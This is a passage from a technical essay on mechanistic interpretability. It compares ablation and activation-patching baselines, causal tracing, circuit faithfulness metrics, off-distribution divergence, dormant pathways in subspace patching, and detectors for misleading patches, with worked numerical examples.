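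An invented example shows both the strength and the limit of Redwood's argument. A component outputs a = +1 on half of all prompts and a = −1 on the other half, so its mean is 0, a value it never produces. In the first case, the next layer uses only the output's size, |a|, which is always 1, so the component carries no usable information. In the second, the next layer uses a itself. The table gives the average squared error in what the next layer computes in each case.

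| Next layer uses | Zero or mean | Random draw | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|a\| | 1 | 0 | 0 (at a = 1 or −1) |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 (at a = 0) |

In the first row, replacing the activation with its mean makes an uninformative component look important, while using a random draw gives the right result. The mean's effect on performance is also hard to predict. If the right output for a prompt is 0.4, changing the layer's output from 1 to 0 reduces the squared error from 0.36 to 0.16, so the ablation appears to help. If the right output is 0.9, the same change raises the error from 0.01 to 0.81.

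In the second row, the component carries information, and replacing it with a random draw does twice as much damage as replacing it with the mean. The random draw has the wrong sign half the time, so the next layer receives wrong information, whereas the mean only removes the information.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson build their method on this distinction. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without a given component, and replace the component's activation with the constant

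a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on a prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss, usually the KL divergence between the two outputs. No formula gives a* for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

They divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may contradict what other components convey. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers and depends entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its normal output is log 2, or 0.69. If the component's activation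 is instead replaced with one from a prompt with the other answer, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite.

No total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant, a*. If a random replacement is independent of the prompt, its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of a* must be spoofing, since a* also contains no information about the individual prompt. If later layers are linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error, a* is the mean, as in the second row of the table above.

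The experiment compared six replacements for the activations of each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI. The matched prompts contained random unrelated names. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
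| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Random draw | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Dataset mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as the dataset mean and 18% as much as a random draw. Li and Janson's argument implies that most of the damage from those two baselines is spoofing. Compared with matched prompts, the optimal constant did 89% as much damage for the median component but only 12% as much on average over all components, so a few components must account for most of the gap.

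Redwood's and Li and Janson's arguments suit different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Replacing an activation with a random draw is a strict test of whether a component is irrelevant, since performance will drop if the model relies on the component's information. But it is a poor measure of how much the component contributes, because wrong information usually harms performance more than missing information does.

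### Optimised constants compared with Gaussian noise

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise to them. They used the facts from Meng and colleagues' study and similar prompts from later work, keeping only those that the model completed correctly. They trained the constants on 60% of these prompts and used the rest to compare this method with the usual noise of three standard deviations.

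Their score is the normalised score, calculated from average probabilities, with no credit for raising a probability above its clean value:

score = 1 − E[max(0, P(clean) − P(restored))] ÷ (E[P(clean)] − E[P(corrupted)])

where P is the probability of the right answer and negative scores count as zero. (The printed formula takes a minimum with zero, which would make every score zero or negative, where it needs a maximum.) On the test prompts, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

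| Restored at the last token of the prompt | Noise | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers 30–34 (highest score for the constant) | at most 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Five attention layers, averaged over windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant, single attention layers produced clear effects. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each scored above 8%, whereas noise usually requires windows of several layers to produce a clear effect. At the subject's positions, windows of nine attention layers had small positive scores almost everywhere under noise, but with the constant the high scores were confined to layers 0–5 and 25–30.

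The higher peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each restored component to make the recovery as complete as possible. The low scores are more informative, because training could only have raised them. Restoring layers 15–23 recovers almost nothing even with a constant trained to maximise that recovery, so those layers probably carry little of the answer to the last position. If so, the 7% under noise may reflect information about the subject that the noise failed to remove.

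The numbers Li and Janson discuss are all for attention, so they don't resolve the disagreement over factual recall, where noise and word replacement gave different results for the middle MLP layers.

### Can the constant restore performance by itself?

Tuning a replacement value to preserve the model's output might repair the model instead of merely disabling a component. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't supply the answer to an individual one. In the tracing experiment, the right answer had a lower probability with the subject constants alone than with noise, so the constants weren't supplying the answers. But a constant can supply whatever the answers have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. It can also cause later layers to use a route that they normally don't use.

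Li and Janson acknowledge the second possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. GPT-2 small's backup name movers are evidence against this view, at least for IOI. A neutral constant could activate such heads and make the component they replace look unimportant, whereas a misleading random value might not.

The objection matters most for circuits, where the experimenter tunes constants for everything outside the circuit at once. Li and Janson tested it by comparing random sets of connections with circuits found by a search. If the constants could produce the behaviour without the right components, the random sets should do nearly as well. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model's output for circuits with 400–500 connections on IOI and 200–300 on greater-than.

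| Replacement outside the circuit | IOI, random | IOI, searched | Greater-than, random | Greater-than, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 4.53 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.033 |
| Random draw | 6.53 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.056 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 4.26 | 0.19 | 1.79 | 0.021 |
| Optimal constant | 2.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.029 |

Random circuits performed far worse than searched ones with every type of replacement, so the optimised constants can't make an arbitrary part of the model do the task. To save computation, Li and Janson trained the random circuits' constants for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but they report that further training barely helped in a smaller sample of these circuits.

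This answers only the simplest version of the objection. On IOI, the optimal constants lowered the loss of random circuits by 40% compared with means, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reduced spoofing from any help the constants themselves give with the task. A random circuit is also unlikely to contain a complete alternative route, whereas the search looks for connections and constants that work well together, so it could find a route that the intact model doesn't use. A stronger test would disable the resulting circuit in the intact model and check whether the behaviour breaks.

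The same ambiguity affects another of Li and Janson's arguments. When they used optimal constants, the best circuit found by search had a loss only 29% below that of Wang and colleagues' circuit with the same number of connections. With the other replacements, the loss was 84–85% lower, even for smaller circuits. Li and Janson infer that the older replacements exaggerate the faults of a circuit that is roughly right. But tuned constants could also have compensated for parts the circuit lacks.

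The table also shows that the effect of random draws depends on the pool of prompts. Compared with matched prompts, random draws raised the loss of the searched circuits about ninefold on IOI but less than threefold on greater-than. All the greater-than prompts share one template, so a random draw changes only the noun and the years. The IOI prompts have many templates, so a random draw can put activations from a different sentence structure at nearly every position.

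### How circuit scores change with the replacement

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested published circuits with several kinds of ablation. For IOI they used Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit ÷ average logit difference of the full model × 100%

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test.

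| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Disable connections instead of whole heads | much higher; median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use random draws instead of means | lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more prompts with unrelated names | higher |
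| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favour of the right name is larger in the circuit than in the full model. Some combinations also gave scores below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero.

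Wang and colleagues averaged activations over about seven prompts per template. If the names make an activation vary with standard deviation s, an average of seven still differs from the true mean by about s/√7, or 0.38s, so it retains traces of particular names.

In a sports task, Pythia-2.8B must identify whether a named athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with means, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the published circuit were right 0% of the time, because those activations, unlike the means, supplied a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the 0%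 doesn't refute them.

Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so its true circuit was known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token. Position is the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from a random prompt preserves this information, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the information, and the connection becomes essential. An earlier study had searched for the circuit using values from random prompts but checked the results against the circuit needed when values are replaced with zeros, and all three of its search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit for the matching kind of ablation, and adapted two of the methods to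 work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts. For IOI, they recommend zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and means if it should include only the choice between names. This is convincing for the replacement value, where neither option is wrong, but some other differences between ablation methods do have a correct answer. Miller and colleagues agree, for instance, that experimenters should test a circuit made of connections by disabling connections.

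They also suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, with another method. The IOI results can't show this, because Miller and colleagues rescored one fixed circuit instead of searching for new ones. Méloux and colleagues did extract new circuits, and the ones they found using means differed from the ones they found using matched prompts mainly in size. That suggests a milder problem than a different algorithm, but the comparison left out zeros, which changed the circuit in the compiled model.

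## The objection that corrupted runs are unlike the model's normal operation

Zhang and Nanda prefer word replacement mainly because they worry that noise puts a model in states it never reaches in normal use. The argument behind this worry has four steps:

1. Noised embeddings never occur in training.
2. They push the model's internal states off-distribution, outside the range that ordinary text produces.
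3. Components may act differently in such states.
4. The effect of restoring a component in a noised run therefore need not show what the component does on ordinary text.

### The evidence for each step

The first step is true by construction, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens with one embedding each, and random noise has practically no chance of turning one of these embeddings exactly into another. But models cope with sentences they have never seen, so an input can be new without causing trouble. Whether it causes trouble depends on how unusual it is. In the idealised calculation given earlier, standard noise leaves an embedding about three times as far from the average embedding as a typical token's is.

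The evidence for the second step is mostly suggestive. Under noise, the name movers in GPT-2 small divided their attention almost evenly between the two names, and head 0.10 lost its usual attention pattern. Noise clearly changes the internal states, but ordinary text without a repeated name might produce similar states. A direct test would compare activations layer by layer between noised runs and a large sample of ordinary text.

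The third step has direct support only on IOI. Head 0.10 normally helps, but restoring its clean output under noise did harm. Restoring the S-inhibition heads repaired about half as much of the damage under noise as after word replacement. The disagreement over factual recall adds no support, because nobody knows independently which layers matter there.

The fourth step follows from the others, but it shows only that a trace could mislead, not that any trace has. However strange the noised state is, the peak at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL still shows that restoring a clean activation there can repair much of the damage from noise. The objection applies to the further claim that the model relies on layer 15 in the same way when the prompt is undamaged.

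This further claim is safer when a patch restores nearly all of the answer's lost probability, because the later activations are then probably close to their clean values. An experimenter could check this by measuring how far those activations are from the clean ones. Meng and colleagues' best single patch recovered less than half of the lost probability on average, so much of the later computation must still have differed from the clean run.

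### The earlier debate about feature attribution

Researchers had a similar argument about feature attribution, which ranks parts of an input, such as pixels or words, by their influence on a model's output. A common test removes the highest-ranked features and measures how much worse the model does. Liu and Chen point out that such methods have a related out-of-distribution problem. For example, a photograph with grey patches in place of the removed pixels is unlike the training images, so the model may fail because of the patches rather than the missing information.

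Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) dealt with this by retraining. They removed the pixels ranked highest by an attribution method from both the training and test images, trained a new model, and measured its accuracy. Because the new model had been trained on images with pixels removed, a drop in accuracy had to come from lost information. Many popular attribution methods were no better than a random ranking.

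Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave another reason for concern in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which shouldn't influence an explanation. They proposed including inputs with missing features in training.

*Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) defended interventions that break natural correlations. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Changing x₂ alone creates an input that never occurs, but the unchanged output correctly shows that the model ignores x₂. Analysts who insist on natural inputs have to change both features together, and may then wrongly conclude that x₂ influences the output.

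This defence also applies to activations. If two attention heads always vary together on ordinary text, an experimenter can tell them apart only by changing one without the other. Isolating a component therefore means creating unnatural combinations of activations, whatever the corrupted prompt. But the defence justifies patching better than it justifies adding noise, because noising the subject only creates the baseline and doesn't isolate anything inside the model. A natural prompt would often work as the baseline instead.

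Retraining applies less well to patching. Training a language model on noised embeddings would make them normal inputs, but it would also produce a different model, which might retrieve facts by a different route. Hooker and colleagues could accept a new model because they wanted to know how much information the pixels contain, whereas a patching experiment is meant to show how one particular model works. The concern about random starting weights does apply, and researchers could test it by tracing several models that differ only in those weights. If the peaks varied more across models under noise than under word replacement, that would be evidence against using noise.

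### Word replacement also mixes two runs

A defender of noise can reply that replacing words creates unnatural states too. Suppose an experimenter copies the Eiffel Tower activation at the last subject token, in a middle layer, into the Colosseum run. Later positions already contain information about the Colosseum from earlier layers, and now they also receive information about the Eiffel Tower. Although both prompts are normal, no ordinary sentence produces this mixture.

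Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a case in which such a mixture gives the wrong impression. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the model's answer depends on the sign of y. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y |
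|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Second input | 3, 3, −1, −1 | −1 |
| First input with h₂ from the second | 1, 3, 1, 1 | −1 |

The patch gives exactly the same result as the second input, as if h₂ carried the answer. The patched state combines values that each occur naturally, but not together. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if the inputs vary in only a few directions.

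Word replacement doesn't avoid off-distribution states, as the reply says, but that doesn't make it as bad as adding noise. With word replacement, both runs are natural until the patch mixes them, whereas a noised run is already abnormal before the patch. The IOI results for the S-inhibition heads fit this difference. Optimal ablation doesn't avoid off-distribution states either, because it chooses a constant for its effect on the output, not for its resemblance to a natural activation.

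### How often patches leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues prove that mixing must sometimes produce an off-distribution state. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Two of them lie on its edge:

source = c + (r, 0)

target = c + (0, r)

A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives the point c + (r, r). This point is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

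They extend this to other shapes. Swapping coordinates between activations in a set always gives a result inside the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

The proof shows that some swaps leave the set, but not how many or how far. If the points fill the disc evenly, a swap between two random points lands outside it only about 9.5% of the time, and never further than r√2 from the centre. Swaps leave the set much more often when the coordinates are correlated. If the two coordinates are always equal, for example, the natural points lie on a diagonal line, and every swap between two different points leaves it.

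Most experiments described so far copy a whole vector, such as the output of one head, from a real run. The same reasoning then applies to the combination of that vector with the others in the patched run. This combination is sure to be natural only if any value at the patched location can occur with any values elsewhere. That isn't true in transformers, because attention computes later positions partly from earlier ones.

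Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three methods cause in language models:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between two groups' average activations.
- *Sparse autoencoders* rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn directions in activation space, so that patching along them changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts.

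Grant and colleagues compared altered and natural activations by earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. They didn't measure Gaussian noising or the patching of whole components, so we can't use their comparison to judge which of these diverges more. For noise, they cite the attention patterns that Zhang and Nanda found.

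### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it doesn't affect later computation that matters to the claim. The simplest case is a change that the next weight matrix maps to zero. In another case, the model uses only the sign of a feature. To illustrate their example with invented numbers, suppose two features rise together, so natural states include (1, 0.5) and (4, 2), and later layers respond only to the sign of the second feature. Copying that feature's value from the first state into the other gives (4, 0.5), a combination that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because 0.5 and 2 are both positive.

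A *pernicious* divergence activates a pathway that natural inputs do not activate, or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues illustrate the first kind using a small network with three hidden units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

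The score is the sum of the three units, and the network assigns an input to class A if the score is positive. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state minus the average class B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each class B state.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
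| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision to class A, so both appear to succeed. But in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while in case 2 it comes from unit 1, which class A also uses.

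To confirm this, Grant and colleagues move the patched states to the nearest point between the two class A states, and the effect disappears. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the nearest point is the average of the two class A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network doesn't assign even this average to class A. Moving the patched states there therefore also removes the effect in case 2, where unit 3 didn't contribute to it.

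The other kind of pernicious divergence can go unnoticed in testing. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can switch the output to a third class, C. After the case 1 patch, the switch happens once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states need a signal above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put the natural limit at 1, where the score for C turns positive, but C must also beat a rival score of at least 0.25.) An experimenter who tests only weak signals would miss this difference. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far an intervention diverges.

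A divergence does no harm if a researcher only wants to control the output, because unit 3 works as well as any other unit for that purpose. The divergence matters if the researcher claims that the network normally reaches class A this way.

### A training loss that reduces divergence

To keep interventions closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train DAS. For each patched activation ĥ, they collect natural activations with the properties that the patched one should have and average them to get a target h*. The penalty is

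L = ½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The training loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε × L, where ε sets the weight of the penalty. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering DAS's accuracy.

They also trained DAS on artificial data with known features, using a version of the penalty that covers only the relevant directions. The distance along those directions was 0.032 with the ordinary DAS loss and 0.007 with the penalty alone, and accuracy with the penalty was at least as good (99.9% against 99.7%). Across 30 trained alignments, those with less divergence worked better on classes that DAS had not seen in training. These results give a practical reason to reduce divergence, though they come from a simple synthetic task.

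The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The target is an average of natural states, but their three-unit network shows that an average of class A states need not belong to class A. The method also can't be applied directly to causal tracing, because it adjusts a learned direction and standard Gaussian noise isn't learned.

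### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

The idea of hidden pathways had come up earlier in work on DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along one direction can produce the right answer through a part of the model that normally does nothing. If v is a direction of length 1, and p(A) and p(B) are the projections of two activations onto it, then patching from A into B gives

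patched activation = activation of B + [p(A) − p(B)] × v

The problem occurs when v combines two directions. The first has different values on the two prompts but does not affect later layers. The second is dormant, meaning that it can change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Because the first direction makes p(A) and p(B) differ, the formula adds some of the second.

A network from their paper with three hidden values shows this. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but the third value, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

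Makelov and colleagues report the same effect on IOI. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They expect such directions to be common, because an MLP's hidden layer has many directions that its output weights map to zero. They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like those ROME makes. An edit could then work through a dormant pathway even where the model doesn't store the fact, which would explain why causal traces predicted editing success poorly.

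Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these effects are facts about how a network represents information, and ordinary activation patching produces them too. They also criticize the test for an illusion, which removes the part of v that later layers ignore and checks whether the effect shrinks. In the network above, the correct direction is the third value alone. Patching along it gives 5, but after the removal the patch gives only 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies it as an illusion.

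That counterexample depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but expect it to make the apparent illusion larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because with a single output both directions leave the same remaining part, so the network is too simple to settle whether the test works.

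Wu and colleagues have a stronger complaint about the IOI evidence. Patching along the directions in MLP layers produced the predicted answer in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2's accuracy on the task was 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the drop in logit difference, which can show a real effect too small to change the answer.

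A dormant direction is less of a concern when an experiment patches whole activations between two normal prompts, because the direction has the same value in both runs and copying it changes nothing. Adding noise to the subject may make the direction vary, even if it stays constant on ordinary text. Restoring a clean activation would then also undo a disturbance in a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and this would appear in the trace as recovery of the answer.

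### Known cases for testing detectors

In an unmodified model, nobody knows which successful patches work through the wrong mechanism, so methods for detecting them are hard to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, which Liu and Chen published in September 2026, solves this by adding hidden pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after prompts like "The king from Paris said that".

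Each pathway unit reads one direction u in the input x of a later MLP layer:

activation = ReLU(u·x − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays at zero on all of them and the model behaves as before. An intervention that raises u·x above b switches the unit on. They planted 24 units at a time, with four kinds of pathway. *Silent* pathways write directly to the output, *hijacking* pathways drive one existing neuron, and *distributed* pathways drive 64. *In-range* pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is abnormal.

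They then ran about 1.4 million interventions and repeated the measurements with the pathways switched off. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the intended answer but the answer changed back without the pathways.

Four of the detectors examine only the patched activation. Two measure its distance from similar natural activations. A third uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activation is from the average relative to the natural variation in each direction. The fourth, from Grant and colleagues, isolates the off-distribution part of the activation, adds it to natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. Another detector measures how unusual the activations in later layers are.

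Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the decision depends on unusual activity. It reruns the patched model while forcing later MLP neurons to stay within the ranges seen in natural runs that give the same answer. With LD for the logit difference,

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × [LD − LD(restricted)]) ÷ median natural |LD|

If a patch gives a logit difference of 3 and the restriction lowers it to −1, the drop is 4. With a natural median of 4, HPC is 4/4 = 1. A second version first moves the later activations to nearby natural combinations.

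Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Silent, hijacking or distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from nearby natural directions (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
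| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC, neuron ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, nearby natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two detectors often did worse than chance because the patches that worked through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations can trigger a hidden pathway, while genuinely changing the answer often takes a larger one. Distance from natural activations at the patched site is therefore a poor way to tell whether a patch is misleading.

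HPC has an advantage partly because restricting a silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen use to label the cases. They treat in-range pathways as the real test, and the results there vary widely. Averaging over configurations also makes HPC look somewhat better than pooling all the interventions does. On GPT-2's pronoun task, the neuron-range version scores 0.83–0.87 on the first three kinds of pathway with averaging, but 0.68–0.77 with pooling. Running one configuration on a different graphics processor lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76.

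Optimised interventions were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task in a model with any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty made false successes less frequent but didn't eliminate them, and 92–100% of the remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

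They also applied HPC to the unmodified models. Copying a whole activation from one normal prompt to another never produced a success with HPC above 1 on any task or model, which is some evidence that the mixing in word-replacement experiments does little harm on these tasks. But HPC had caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three kinds of planted pathway and at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways, so it could easily have missed abnormal combinations here. The only warning sign came from Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement had HPC above 1 when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the main directions of variation.

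Liu and Chen didn't test Gaussian noise, so we can't tell from these results how often causal tracing works through a hidden pathway. HPC requires a choice between two answers and restricts only MLP neurons at the last position. A version for causal tracing would also have to cover attention and the subject's position.

### The distance threshold in reward-lens

Some software warns users about off-distribution patches. One example is *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its patching tool computes the Mahalanobis distance D between a patched activation and a sample of natural ones, and by default flags the patch if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and harmless otherwise.

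None of the experiments in Nadaf's paper tests this threshold, and the formula suggests that it is far too low. For normally distributed data, the average D² equals the number of dimensions. The two reward models in the paper have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation has a D of about 64. Even with 10 dimensions, about 95% of natural points would have a D above 2. Unless the code rescales the distance, the tool flags nearly everything, and "pernicious" means only that the patch had a sizeable effect.

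A better threshold would be a high percentile of D among natural activations that the tool hadn't used to estimate the distribution. That would correct the false-alarm rate on natural activations, but it wouldn't make the label "pernicious" reliable. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance identified wrong-mechanism successes well in some models and worse than chance in others. Effect size doesn't distinguish them either, since patches that work through the model's normal mechanism can also have large effects.
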